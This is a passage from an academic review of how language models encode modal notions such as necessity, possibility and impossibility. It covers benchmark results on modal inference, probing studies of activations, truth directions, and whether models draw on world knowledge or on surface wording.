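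$$\Box(u \vee d)\ \text{is true, but}\ \Box u \vee \Box d\ \text{is false;} \qquad \Diamond u \wedge \Diamond d\ \text{is true, but}\ \Diamond(u \wedge d)\ \text{is false.}$$

Almost all the models, including the best, accepted both invalid inferences: from "must be upstairs or downstairs" to "must be upstairs or must be downstairs", and from "might be upstairs and might be downstairs" to "might be both".

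Their command of duality also broke down inside longer arguments. Holliday and colleagues used arguments like this one:

- Fido is inside, or else he must be in the garden.
- It isn't true that he must be in the garden.
- So he is inside.

Someone who doesn't know which of the two places Fido is in can accept both premises without concluding that he is inside. Many models accepted the argument anyway. They rejected it when the second premise was "Fido might not be in the garden", although they agreed elsewhere that the two versions of that premise are equivalent. Holliday and colleagues suggest that the models overgeneralise from a familiar pattern, "A or B; not B; therefore A", which only the "not must" version fits. The models are sensitive here to the form of the words rather than to the logical content that the two versions share.

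Newer models still make similar errors when they have to answer immediately. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, on inferences with "must", "probably" and "might". One prompt states that Savir must be at the party and asks whether it is true that he will probably be there. To detect models that favour "yes" or "no", they calculated each model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was "yes" and those whose correct answer was "no", and used the lower figure as its score. Only nine models scored above 50 per cent, and only ten did when the researchers left out the negated questions, so negation does not explain all the errors.

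Reasoning before answering makes a large difference. Andrieu and Sileo (2026), in *Same Formulas, Different Semantics*, tested whether models could tell if a conclusion follows under a stated rule about which worlds are possible from which. For example, if an alarm is sounding, does it follow that, in every world possible from this one, it is possible that the alarm is sounding? It does if the rule says that whenever one world is possible from another, the reverse also holds, because this world is then possible from each of those worlds. If the rule says only that any world possible in two steps is also possible in one, this world may not be possible from those worlds, so the conclusion doesn't follow. A model had to answer correctly under both rules to get credit. A model that ignored the rules would score 0, and one that looked only at the rule without reading the formula could score 50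 per cent.

Without reasoning, four of the five models scored between 2.5 and 25 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 65. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 4.4 to 88.1 per cent on identical prompts, so its low score without reasoning doesn't show that it lacked the ability. Judgments of necessity should depend on the range of possibilities the model has just read about, and its immediate answers often didn't.

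Models also have trouble with the deontic flavour, which concerns obligation and permission. If it is possible to follow all the rules, anything you must do is also something you may do. According to *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), even the best models were often inconsistent when inferring permission from obligation.

### The duality test

All of these results concern answers. To find out what models encode before they answer, one could use the fact that English has several ways of making the same modal claim. "It is impossible that p", "It is not possible that p" and "It is necessary that not p" have the same content in different words. "It is not impossible that p" keeps the word "impossible" but reverses the claim. The full set has twelve sentences:

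| Content | With "possible" | With "impossible" | With "necessary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| p is impossible | not possible that p | impossible that p | necessary that not p |
| p is possible | possible that p | not impossible that p | not necessary that not p |
| p is necessary | not possible that not p | impossible that not p | necessary that p |
| p is not necessary | possible that not p | not impossible that not p | not necessary that p |

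Sentences in the same row are logically equivalent, and those in the same column share a modal word. Researchers could record the activation at each sentence's final full stop and see which sentences have similar activations.

The surface account predicts grouping by column, with "not impossible" close to "impossible". The logical-form account predicts grouping by row, even when p is about invented things such as daxes and feps. The bottom two rows help detect a signal that tracks only whether the number of negations is odd or even. If the "im-" in "impossible" counts as a negation, every sentence in the first row has one negation and every sentence in the second has none or two, so such a signal would separate these rows perfectly. But it would also group "p is impossible" with "p is not necessary", since the sentences in the last row have one negation or three.

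The world-knowledge account predicts that what p describes will matter. To test this, researchers could put "possible" or "impossible" in front of an event with ice or an event with fire. Let w be +1 for "impossible" and −1 for "possible", and let e be +1 for fire and −1 for ice. Then the score of a sentence along a modal difference vector is

$$s = c + \alpha w + \beta e + \gamma w e$$

where c is the average score. A large α would mean that the vector responds to the modal claim, or to the word that makes it. A large β would mean that it responds to the event, whatever the sentence claims about it. This would fit the world-knowledge account, but also the surface account, because "fire" is an odd word after "chilled a drink using" in either case. The γ term compares the two true sentences ("impossible" with fire, "possible" with ice) with the two false ones. The surface account would have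 the most trouble with a large γ, since it requires combining the modal with a fact about fire.

No published study appears to have run this test on activations. The closest evidence from models' answers is another result from Hasan and colleagues, who compared "Is it incorrect that…?" with "Is it not correct that…?", which differ in the same way as "impossible" and "not possible". Across this pair and a similar one using "invalid" and "not valid", accuracy was 52.3 per cent with the prefix and 33.6 per cent with the separate "not". Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5 to 17.5 per cent. Removing the "not" reverses the right answer, so the 82.5 per cent of answers it got wrong would have been right without the "not". Hasan and colleagues recognise that these answers are not clearly mistakes, because people often use "Is it not correct that…?" to invite agreement. Statements such as "It is not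 possible that p" don't have this ambiguity.

Research on how activations represent negation is closely related. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ only in a negation word, and its examples of such words include "cannot", which is also a modal. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) computes a negation direction by averaging the differences between positive and negated sentences in four languages, much as Lepori and colleagues computed their modal difference vectors. Such a direction could not pass the duality test by itself. If each negation moved the activation by the same vector n, two negations would move it by 2n, whereas logic requires them to return it to its starting point. To treat "not impossible" as "possible", a model has to do more than add the effects of the two negations.

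Even a model that did this might not put the two phrases in exactly the same place. "It's not impossible that she'll win" usually suggests she probably won't, so an intermediate position for "not impossible" could reflect this usage and wouldn't by itself favour the surface account. "It is necessary that not p" is also rare in English, so researchers would need to check that any grouping didn't just reflect length or frequency.

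### Necessary and contingent truths

A sentence can be necessary without containing a modal word. "2 + 2 = 4" could not have been false, while "Paris is in France" is a *contingent* truth, one that could have been false. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that models have no way to tell the two kinds apart, because training texts contain both without labels. But the texts don't label nouns and verbs either, and models learn to use those differently. People also support the two kinds of claim in different ways, with proofs for theorems and observations for geography. Experiments are needed to find out whether models pick up on this difference.

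Models rate necessary truths as more settled than doubtful claims. In *From Scalars to Tensors* (2026), three models rated how indeterminate "2+2=4", "All bachelors are unmarried" and "It is raining or it is not raining" were. The ratings were about 25 times lower than those for uncertain statements. But this comparison can't separate necessity from certainty, since a well-known contingent fact about Paris might get the same ratings.

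Models process the truth of arithmetic and factual statements differently, but this may reflect how much computation the statements take rather than whether they are necessary or contingent. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that a signal for the truth of factual statements emerges in early layers, though it becomes separate from features such as negation only in the middle layers. The signal for arithmetic keeps developing through the late layers. Arithmetic truths are necessary and most factual ones are contingent, but a model also has to calculate a sum, whereas it can recall where Paris is. The same study supports the explanation based on computation. When factual statements required counting over a list of more than two items, truth directions could fail to generalise, with accuracy at chance, even though the facts were still contingent.

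Other results suggest that models use much the same signal for necessary and contingent truths. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines probes from a 2023 study by Marks and Tegmark, who trained them on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, which are necessarily true or necessarily false. The probes correctly classified 97 per cent of statements about what Spanish words mean in English, which depends on convention. A classifier that used only the wording scored 49 per cent. The probes therefore detected something that is not specific to necessity.

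The probe's accuracy depended heavily on its training set. A probe trained only on "larger than" statements classified just 7 per cent of the "smaller than" statements correctly in a model with 13 billion parameters, and 55 per cent in one with 70 billion. In the smaller model, the probe may have learned whether the first number was the larger one, a test that gives the wrong answer for "smaller than" statements. So even among necessary truths, a probe can score well on its training topic without detecting truth, let alone necessity.

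*When the Pure Reasoner Meets the Impossible Object* (Amouhadi, 2026) is the only one of these studies about the contrast between *analytic* statements, which are true by virtue of meaning, and *synthetic* statements, whose truth depends on the world. However, it doesn't test that contrast. Amouhadi fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one of them on 950 tautologies and dictionary definitions. The other was meant to represent synthetic statements, but it was trained on 110 examples asserting that an invented object, Artifact Alpha, is both a square and a circle. These are contradictions, so the study includes no contingent truths.

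Amouhadi then asked each version about Artifact Alpha 500 times. The original model proposed a shape that reconciles the two descriptions, such as a cylinder, in 9 per cent of its answers. The model trained on contradictions did so in 1 per cent, and it chose just one of the two shapes in 30.8 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent for the original. Amouhadi interprets this as a collapse into dogmatism. But about 205 of the 500 answers from the model trained on contradictions fall outside these two groups and the 136 that the study left unclassified. If the categories cover everything, those 205 answers affirmed both shapes, and the model's most common response was to repeat what it had been taught in training. The results table leaves out the analytic version, so readers can't compare the two kinds of training.

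The evidence from activations has the same problem. Amouhadi recorded 21 vectors, one for each of seven prompts in each of three versions of the model, and a classifier identified the version every time. This shows that fine-tuning changed the last layer. The two fine-tuned versions also differed in the amount of training data and in the learning rate, which was ten times as high for training on the contradictions. All three versions received the same prompts about Artifact Alpha, so the vectors can't show how any version represents a necessary truth as opposed to a contingent one.

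No study appears to have isolated necessity in activations. Doing so would require sentences that separate it from the need to calculate:

| | Necessary | Contingent |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled | All bachelors are unmarried | Paris is in France |
| Calculated | 347 + 286 = 633 | Mozart was 13 when Napoleon was born |

A direction for necessity would have to distinguish the columns in both rows. Researchers could compute it from the recalled truths and test it on the calculated ones, which differ in wording and subject matter.

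## The case that models draw on world knowledge

Logical form and modal words don't distinguish chilling a drink with snow from chilling it with fire. To judge which is possible, a person has to know that chilling means lowering the temperature, that a drink gets colder next to something colder, and that snow is colder than a drink while fire is hotter. According to the world-knowledge account, models have learned regularities like these, and the signal for impossible events reflects them.

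Models can learn a lot from text about what things can and can't do. People write about fires that boil kettles and about snow that numbs fingers. Even if nobody has written that fire can't chill a drink, a model could infer it by combining what it has learned about fire with what it has learned about chilling. The world-knowledge account therefore depends on models being able to generalise. It would count against the account if models could judge only events that resemble descriptions in their training text, or if their judgments depended more on the wording than on the event.

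### Event knowledge in sentence scores

Kauf and colleagues tested five models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, on 1,215 sentence pairs from three datasets. The first dataset has 391 pairs, each counted twice because it has an active and a passive version. The second has 395 pairs and the third has 38. The table gives the average share of pairs in which the five models preferred the plausible sentence. The third column shows how far apart people rated the two sentences on a scale from 0 to 1.

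| Plausible sentence | Implausible sentence | Gap in people's ratings | People correct | Models correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop | The laptop bought the teacher | 0.78 | 100% | 96% |
| The actor won the award | The actor won the battle | 0.55 | 99% | 89% |
| The cop is arresting the criminal | The criminal is arresting the cop | 0.76 | 100% | 85% |
| The nanny tutored the boy | The boy tutored the nanny | 0.38 | 95% | 78% |

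The near-perfect score in the first row is weaker evidence for the account than it looks. People find a criminal arresting a cop almost as implausible as a laptop buying a teacher, yet the models make nearly four times as many errors on pairs like the arrest example. Something besides implausibility must therefore help them with pairs like the laptop example. Kauf and colleagues suggest that it is the violation of a selectional restriction, which a model can learn from the kinds of nouns that appear with each verb. The comparison is rough because there are only 38 pairs like the arrest example.

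The lower scores are more informative about world knowledge. The verb "tutor" allows a boy to tutor his nanny, and both sentences contain the same words. To prefer one of them, a model needs some information about who usually teaches whom. Kauf and colleagues also tested four simpler systems based on word statistics. One reached 90 per cent on the laptop pairs, but on the tutoring pairs the four scored between about 49 and 62 per cent, and only one did better than chance. The simpler systems had typically been trained on much less text, so the language models' advantage may come partly from their additional training data.

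Kauf and colleagues suggest that reporting bias may explain some of the models' errors on unlikely events. If people write about boys tutoring nannies out of proportion to how often it happens, a model may come to consider it about as likely as nannies tutoring boys. Still, accuracy on the tutoring pairs rose steadily with model size.

### When the wording changes

If a score reflects knowledge of events, it should stay the same when the wording changes but the event doesn't. Kauf and colleagues correlated the scores of matched sentences to find out:

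| Second version of "The teacher bought the laptop" | Same words? | Same event? | Correlation for people | Correlation for models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laptop bought the teacher | yes | no | −0.29 | 0.57 to 0.95 |
| The laptop was bought by the teacher | yes | yes | 0.96 | 0.79 to 0.93 |
| The instructor purchased the computer | no | yes | 0.90 | 0.27 to 0.56 |

(The models' range in the first row also covers the tutoring pairs, for which people's correlation was −0.17 and not significant.)

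Kauf and colleagues take the strong correlation between models' scores for active and passive sentences as evidence that models generalise across grammatical forms. But the surface account also predicts this correlation, because the two versions share their main words. The other comparisons distinguish the accounts better. People's ratings depend on the event and hardly at all on the wording, whereas models' scores correlate more strongly for different events in the same words than for the same event in different words. In BERT, the correlation was as high as 0.95 when the event changed and only 0.27 when the wording changed.

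These results favour the surface account, in which raw sentence scores mostly reflect wording. They are compatible with the accuracies in the first table because minimal pairs remove most of the influence of wording, leaving the smaller influence of the event. On a scale from 0 to 1, sentence scores for plausible and implausible sentences differed on average by 0.19 for the laptop type and 0.06 for the tutoring type, while people's ratings differed by 0.78 and 0.38.

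### Plausibility inside the layers

Kauf and colleagues' probes of the models' activations give mixed evidence that models draw on world knowledge. Probes trained on the laptop pairs reached the highest accuracy that people's ratings allowed, but they did worse on the tutoring pairs. They may have learned that a sentence is implausible when an inanimate thing acts on a person. Probes trained on active sentences and tested on passive ones fell below 50 per cent accuracy in early layers, as they would if they had learned to label any sentence implausible when it begins with an inanimate thing.

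Probes trained on the tutoring pairs couldn't use animacy, since both nouns name people. They did about as well on the laptop pairs as on new tutoring pairs. So the activations contain some mark of implausibility that doesn't depend on things acting on people. This result favours the world-knowledge account more than any other in the study.

A simpler explanation is that the probe may only detect whether the noun that more often names the one who acts comes first. Teachers act more often than laptops, so this shortcut would carry over to the laptop pairs. Researchers could test this with verbs that reverse the usual roles. For example, cops arrest criminals but criminals bribe cops, so a probe that relied on the nouns alone would get one of the two wrong.

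Kauf and colleagues recommend testing impossible events that break no selectional restriction, such as "She gave birth to her mother" or "After 10 coin tosses, she got 12 heads." The second is arithmetically impossible whatever the laws of nature, so it belongs with contradictions. *Shades of Zero* supplies events that break a law of nature without violating the verb's selectional restrictions.

### People's categories and models' probabilities

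Hu and colleagues first tested whether people recognise the four modal categories in their 70 items. People sorted the sentences reliably and distinguished inconceivable events from impossible ones. An earlier version of the study also timed people as they judged whether events were possible. They were slowest on improbable events, faster on impossible ones, and faster still on inconceivable ones. Apparently, people can dismiss scooping ice cream using sadness without thinking about how ice cream behaves, but they have to work out whether an improbable event could happen.

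The models' probabilities broadly agreed with people's ratings of how likely the events were. The models can't have reached this agreement just by retrieving memorised sentences, because the sentences are about equally common in all four categories and counts of exact word sequences could not separate neighbouring categories. But they could have reached it by learning which kinds of words go together, and the items weren't designed to rule that out.

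### Predicting how people disagree

People don't always agree on what is possible. Lepori and colleagues asked whether the modal difference vectors could predict how people's answers divide. This is a stricter test than matching the researchers' labels, because a signal might match every label and still carry no information about which cases people find doubtful.

They took the dot product of each sentence's activation with each of three vectors: probable–improbable, improbable–impossible and impossible–inconceivable. A logistic regression then predicted the shares of answers from these three numbers.

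For data in which people could choose only "possible" or "impossible", let p be the predicted share answering "possible" and q the actual share. The regression chooses its weights to minimise the total over all sentences of

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

For a single sentence, this is smallest when p equals q. The regression is therefore trained to reproduce a 53–47 split rather than round it to "possible".

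They used leave-one-out cross-validation, predicting the answers for each sentence from a regression fitted to all the others. For comparison, they fitted similar regressions that used the log probability of the sentence, principal components or random vectors instead. The table shows some of their examples for Gemma 2 9B:

| "Someone is about to…" | People answering "possible" | Predicted from vectors | Predicted from log probability |
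|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

On these six sentences, the predictions from the vectors are off by 8 percentage points on average and those from log probability by 37. The sleep examples are the most interesting because they differ only in a unit of time. "Years" is an ordinary word after "for 5", unlike "yesterday" after "chilled a drink using". Sleeping for five years is impossible because of the length of time. The vectors' predictions fall as the time gets longer, while those from log probability hardly change.

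Lepori and colleagues also compared how *divided* people were with how divided the regression predicted they would be. They measured this by entropy, which for two answers is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers split evenly. The entropy of people's answers is 0 for hours, 1.00 for days and 0.29 for years, while the values predicted from the vectors are 0.33, 0.91 and 0.81. The regression correctly predicts the most disagreement about five days, but it predicts far more disagreement about five years than there was.

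The pattern also held beyond the examples the researchers chose. The vectors predicted people's answers better than the alternatives did in the four-way sorting data from *Shades of Zero*, the possible-or-impossible answers from Goulding and colleagues, and a third dataset from *Making Sense of Nonsense*, a companion study by Hu and colleagues. That study includes sentences such as "the number 13 writing a play", and people's judgments of such nonsense were also graded and systematic. Predicting the four-way sorting took all three vectors, while fewer were enough for the two-way choices.

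The comparison put log probability at a disadvantage. It provided one number per sentence, while the vectors provided three. That number also depends on how the sentence begins, not just how it ends, which matters when the regression compares sentences about different things, such as cleaning a car and sleeping. Hu and colleagues' measure, the average surprisal of the ending, would have been a fairer comparison. But the number of features can't fully explain the result, because the principal components and random vectors also provided three and did worse.

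The result for *Shades of Zero* may also be slightly inflated. The vectors came from all 70 of its items, so each held-out sentence in the regression had already influenced them. The other two datasets and the sleep examples don't have this problem.

### What agreement with people can show

The vectors could predict people's answers for two reasons. The model may encode what can happen, which is also what people base their answers on, or it may encode how people write, which is correlated with their answers. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) defines plausibility by how likely an event is to occur in the world rather than in text. It also describes the leading approach as approximating plausibility by the probability that the words occur together, and this approximation makes the two explanations hard to separate.

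A partial correlation would help. Let r_sj be the correlation between the signal and people's judgments, r_st the correlation between the signal and some measure of word association, and r_jt the correlation between the judgments and that measure. Controlling for association leaves

$$r_{sj\cdot t}=\frac{r_{sj}-r_{st}\,r_{jt}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{st}^2)(1-r_{jt}^2)}}$$

If the signal and the judgments correlate at 0.8, association could account for some or all of that agreement, depending on how strongly each correlates with association. If both correlate with it at 0.7, the partial correlation controlling for association is 0.61, so most of the agreement remains. If both correlate with it at 0.9, the partial correlation is −0.05, so none remains. Lepori and colleagues do not report this calculation for their predictions of people's answers.

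Scores along the probable–improbable vector correlate very well with people's ratings of event likelihood, and less well with other properties, including ratings of how often people expect to meet a sentence and probabilities from other language models. The stronger correlation with likelihood may be evidence that models draw on world knowledge, but the likelihood ratings are for the sentences used to make the vectors, while the other properties come from 2,000 unrelated sentences. Measuring all the properties on one set of sentences would settle whether likelihood correlates best.

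The vectors' advantage over log probability is better evidence that models draw on world knowledge. If the vectors only encoded how likely people are to write a sentence, log probability should do about as well, since it is the model's estimate of that likelihood. But a vector that isolated word association could also beat log probability.

Cases in which people's beliefs are wrong are especially useful here. For example, 47 per cent of the participants called it impossible to go five days without sleep, though people have stayed awake for longer. A model that had learned the facts about sleep should disagree with them, while one that had learned what people tend to say about sleep should repeat their mistake. The prediction of 67 per cent can't show which of these a model has learned, because the regression was fitted to people's answers, including their errors. Researchers would need to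 examine the raw scores on many such cases.

People also learn about the world from language. Kauf and colleagues cite research showing that blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals match the incomplete information in what sighted people say. These beliefs are still about animals, though some are false because they come from language. A signal that a model learns from text could likewise reflect knowledge of the world while having the gaps and exaggerations of that text.

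### Intuitive theories

Psychologists explain people's judgments of possibility by *intuitive theories*, the rough causal principles people use to understand physical objects, minds and other domains. On this view, probable and improbable events fit the principles, impossible events violate them, and inconceivable events may break the assumptions the principles depend on. Lepori and colleagues adopt this explanation for people and propose using modal difference vectors to find out what intuitive theories models have.

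Intuitive theories explain why some impossible things seem more impossible than others. In a study by McCoy and Ullman (2019) that Lepori and colleagues cite, people judged it harder for a wizard to conjure a frog out of nothing than to teleport one. Conjuring seems to violate more of what people believe about objects, since a teleported frog already existed. Magic is a good test for models because wizards in stories often conjure things, so word association gives no obvious reason to rank conjuring as the more impossible spell. If the same ranking appeared in a model's activations regardless of wording, it would be hard to explain unless the model had something like a theory of objects.

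The transfer from physical to biological impossibility partly supports the view that models draw on world knowledge. A model that does so needs separate regularities about heat and about bodies, and a common way of marking that an event violates one of them. The transfer is evidence for the common mark. It is weaker evidence that the model applies causal principles, since a general signal that an event is unheard of would transfer just as well.

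The world-knowledge account has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, a model stores many separate regularities, such as that people sleep every night. In the stronger version, it has principles that work together and can be applied to unfamiliar combinations of circumstances. A person with an intuitive theory can also suspend one principle and work out what follows, as in a world where flames are cold. The modal difference vectors have been tested only on sentences about our world, so the results can't show which version is correct.

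### Tests of physical and causal knowledge

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested physical knowledge more directly in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looking for the parts of a model that do physical reasoning. They gave 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning to six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each task consisted of minimal pairs with opposite answers. In one physical example, changing the scene from a calm lake to ploughed earth changes the right answer from reflecting sunlight to absorbing it.

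For each task, they estimated how much every neuron, a single unit in the network, contributed to the answer:

$$\text{contribution of neuron } i \approx \left(a_i^{\text{alt}}-a_i^{\text{orig}}\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}$$

The first factor is the change in the neuron's activation when ploughed earth replaces the lake. The second is how strongly L, the model's preference for one answer over the other, responds to that neuron. The study selected the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task. Tasks from the same domain shared 12.9 per cent of these neurons on average, and tasks from different domains shared 3.0 per cent.

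To check that the neurons mattered, Han and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with those from the opposite version of the problem. Replacing the activations of neurons for one physical task reduced accuracy on other physical tasks by 16.0 per cent, but on tasks from other domains by only 4.1 per cent. The models still wrote well-formed sentences but drew wrong conclusions about the physical world. Replacing the activations of neurons important for language caused grammatical errors but largely preserved the reasoning.

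A defender of the surface account can reply that physical tasks resemble each other because they mention objects and materials. Han and colleagues answer that GPT-2 also represents the meanings of such words, but showed no separation among the three kinds of reasoning. This control is weaker than it sounds, because GPT-2 couldn't do the reasoning tasks, and the neurons that contribute to guesses would probably not form an orderly pattern. Their direct control is more convincing because it showed that the overlap between tasks contained information beyond the prompts' similarity in meaning.

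The study shows that models have components that matter specifically for physical questions and that mostly don't overlap with those for grammar or formal logic. We would expect this if judging a claim about fire and judging a contradiction were different tasks. But a neuron that links lakes with reflections could be storing either an association or a fact about water, and the study doesn't establish which. It also didn't test whether the modal difference vectors depend on these neurons.

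Lepori and colleagues' own intervention provides only suggestive evidence on that point. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B continued "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon" or "bottle of milk". After the researchers added the vector for impossible events, its continuations included "song", "video game" and "snake". Llama 3.2 3B, asked to continue "Someone treated the wound using a", produced "Japanese" and "French", which look more like damaged text than impossible treatments. The continuations became more surprising in the expected order, from improbable to impossible to inconceivable. However, the researchers compared steering only with no steering, so it is unclear how much of the effect any large disturbance would have produced.

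Studies of how models use physical and event knowledge give less favourable results. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, tested whether 20 models could match a statement to the context that makes it plausible, using 4,374 items from 11 domains of knowledge. Every model did worse than people, and the results varied drastically between domains. A model that does well in one domain may therefore do poorly in another, so a result about heat may not extend to the rest of physics. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, and newer models may well do better.

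*Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models use world knowledge to interpret ambiguous phrases. In "the driver of the minister who gave the speech", either person could have given the speech, but the minister is more likely to have given it. The study used similar Turkish phrases, in which the clause comes before the nouns. Native speakers attached the clause to the structurally higher noun (the driver, in the English example) 38.9 percentage points more often when world knowledge favoured that reading than when it didn't. The effect was much weaker and less consistent in the three models tested, and in one it was reversed. But the study compared the probabilities of continuations, so the models may have encoded how plausible the events were without using that information to predict the next words.

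Models also have difficulty when the laws change. *InPhyRe Discovers* (2025) tested models that accept both video and text on examples of invented physics, such as a collision after which one object takes on the colour and shape of the other. The models had to infer the new rule and apply it, which they did only weakly when the examples contradicted their physical knowledge from training. What success they had came largely from the language in the examples rather than the video. This counts against the stronger version of the account, on which a model could suspend one principle and reason with the rest. It also bears on necessity, because what must happen after a collision depends on which physical laws hold.

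The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) attributes many failures of this sort to the limits of text, which it says can't guarantee physical insight. It cites models such as o1 and o3-mini, which had notable deficits in formal physics. Those models are no longer current. Solving a physics problem also takes calculation and several steps of deduction, so a model could fail at it and still know enough to recognise that fire can't chill a drink.

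## Whether impossibility is encoded separately from falsehood, rarity and nonsense

"Someone chilled a drink using fire" describes something impossible, but it is also false, combines words that rarely appear together, and reads oddly. A signal that separates it from "Someone chilled a drink using ice" could track any of these properties. A model might have one signal for all odd sentences, one specifically for impossibility, or several for different kinds of impossibility. This is the first point on which the three accounts differ.

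The surface account would fit best if models had a single signal for every kind of oddness. Fire that chills a drink and a stamp that discovers a cure both involve words that rarely go together, so a measure of how badly words fit together would respond to both. In that case, the representational accounts would have to explain why the model responds in the same way to contradictions, violations of natural law and merely clumsy wording.

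A signal for impossibility itself would respond to broken laws of nature and to contradictions, but not to sentences that are only false, rare or badly written. The surface account would have difficulty explaining such a signal, because "using fire" and "red and not red" share no word cue. Neither representational account predicts it alone, since logical form doesn't explain why the fire example is impossible, and recognizing the contradiction doesn't require knowledge of the world.

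If models have several signals for impossibility, the logical-form account could be right about contradictions and the world-knowledge account about laws of nature. But a model could also have several signals because it responds to several word cues, so finding more than one doesn't by itself refute the surface account.

### Comparing two directions

Researchers compare two signals by measuring the angle between their directions, or by testing whether a probe trained on one distinction works on another. The usual measure of the angle is its cosine:

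$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and that two imaginary models represented three statements like this:

| Statement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Paris is in Spain (false but possible) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Paris is in Spain and not in Spain (impossible) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |

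Model A has a single scale, on which a contradiction is just very false. Model B uses its second number for impossibility. In both models, subtracting the true statement's vector from the false statement's gives a falsehood direction of (1, 0). Subtracting the false statement's vector from the impossible statement's gives (1, 0) in Model A, which has a cosine of 1 with the falsehood direction, and (0, 1) in Model B, which has a cosine of 0.

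Testing transfer gives the same result. Along the falsehood direction, Model A's contradiction scores 2 and its ordinary falsehood scores 1, so a falsehood probe can separate them. In Model B both score 1, so the probe performs at chance. However, the falsehood direction separates the contradiction from the *true* statement in both models, because impossible statements are also false. Comparing impossible statements with true ones therefore can't show whether impossibility is encoded separately.

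Cosines are harder to interpret in real activations. The Gemma model that Lee tested has 2,560 numbers per activation, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. A cosine of 0.2 is ten times that size, even though it looks low. Noise also lowers the cosine between two estimates of the same direction, to about 0.5 if half of each estimate's squared length is noise. Before concluding that two directions differ, researchers should estimate the same direction from two separate halves of the data and check how closely the estimates agree.

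### Truth directions

Work on truth directions shows how a low cosine similarity can mislead even without noise. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction separating true from false statements in Llama 2 models. They subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Lepori and colleagues later computed modal difference vectors in essentially the same way.

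They took the activations at the punctuation mark that ends the statement, because activations at the end of the statement were among the few that strongly influenced a model's answer in an earlier test. In that test, they gave the model the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", asked it to continue with "TRUE" or "FALSE", and replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from a version about Toronto.

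Truth can also be separated from the probability of the text. In the largest model, the log probability of statements about cities correlated with their truth at 0.85, but the correlation was −0.63 when "not" was added to the same statements. For example, the model assigns France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", although that completion makes the statement false. A direction that tracked only probable text would therefore tend to misclassify the negated statements.

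In one layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction separating true from false statements about which country a city is in was roughly perpendicular to the direction separating true from false *negated* statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the activations may reflect both truth and how closely the city is associated with the country. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the model has one concept of truth for plain statements and another for negated ones. The city and country are closely associated in true plain statements, but also in false negated ones such as "Beijing is not in China".

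Let t be the contribution of truth and a the contribution of association. The difference between true and false statements is then (t, a) for plain statements and (t, −a) for negated ones, so

$$\cos = \frac{t^2-a^2}{t^2+a^2}$$

When t and a are equal, the cosine between the two directions is zero, even though truth contributes the same amount to both. A probe made from plain statements also fails to transfer, because it gives true and false negated statements the same score. The average of the two directions is (t, 0), which separates true from false statements of both kinds. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on plain and negated statements together to reduce the effect of features like association.

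The formula fits the results from the 13-billion-parameter model. The two directions were opposite in early layers, as expected if association dominated, then became perpendicular, and finally aligned, as expected if truth dominated.

Directions for impossibility could mislead in the same way. A direction computed from broken laws of nature and another computed from contradictions could be perpendicular even if the model has a common signal for impossibility. If the impossible sentences fit their topic badly in one set and well in the other, the difference in fit could hide a component that both directions share.

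Truth directions are also less universal than the early results suggested. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that not all language models have consistent ones, so a result about one model's truth direction may not hold for another.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

Some philosophers hold that sentences like "Someone chilled a drink using yesterday" have no truth value. If so, such sentences have no natural place on a scale from true to false, and a model might have a third signal for them. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) reports a third signal in 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, but the study used a different kind of statement.

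One study defines a statement as *neither* true nor false for a model if the model's knowledge supports neither the statement nor its negation. Its examples use made-up names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." There are similar examples for medicines and the conditions they treat, and for words and their meanings. Each of the three sets also contains true and false statements about real things, with and without "not".

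For each model, they trained one probe to separate true statements from all others, one to do the same for false statements and one for *neither* statements, then combined the three scores. Their method searches all the tokens in a statement for the signal. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" isn't true or false until "Latvia", and they doubt that a model always carries the information forward to the full stop. The modal difference vectors depend on the model carrying it that far.

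Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified the *neither* statements as true or false, even with a statistical procedure that let them abstain. The three-way probes did much better, and the version that searched all the tokens also generalized best to subjects outside its training data.

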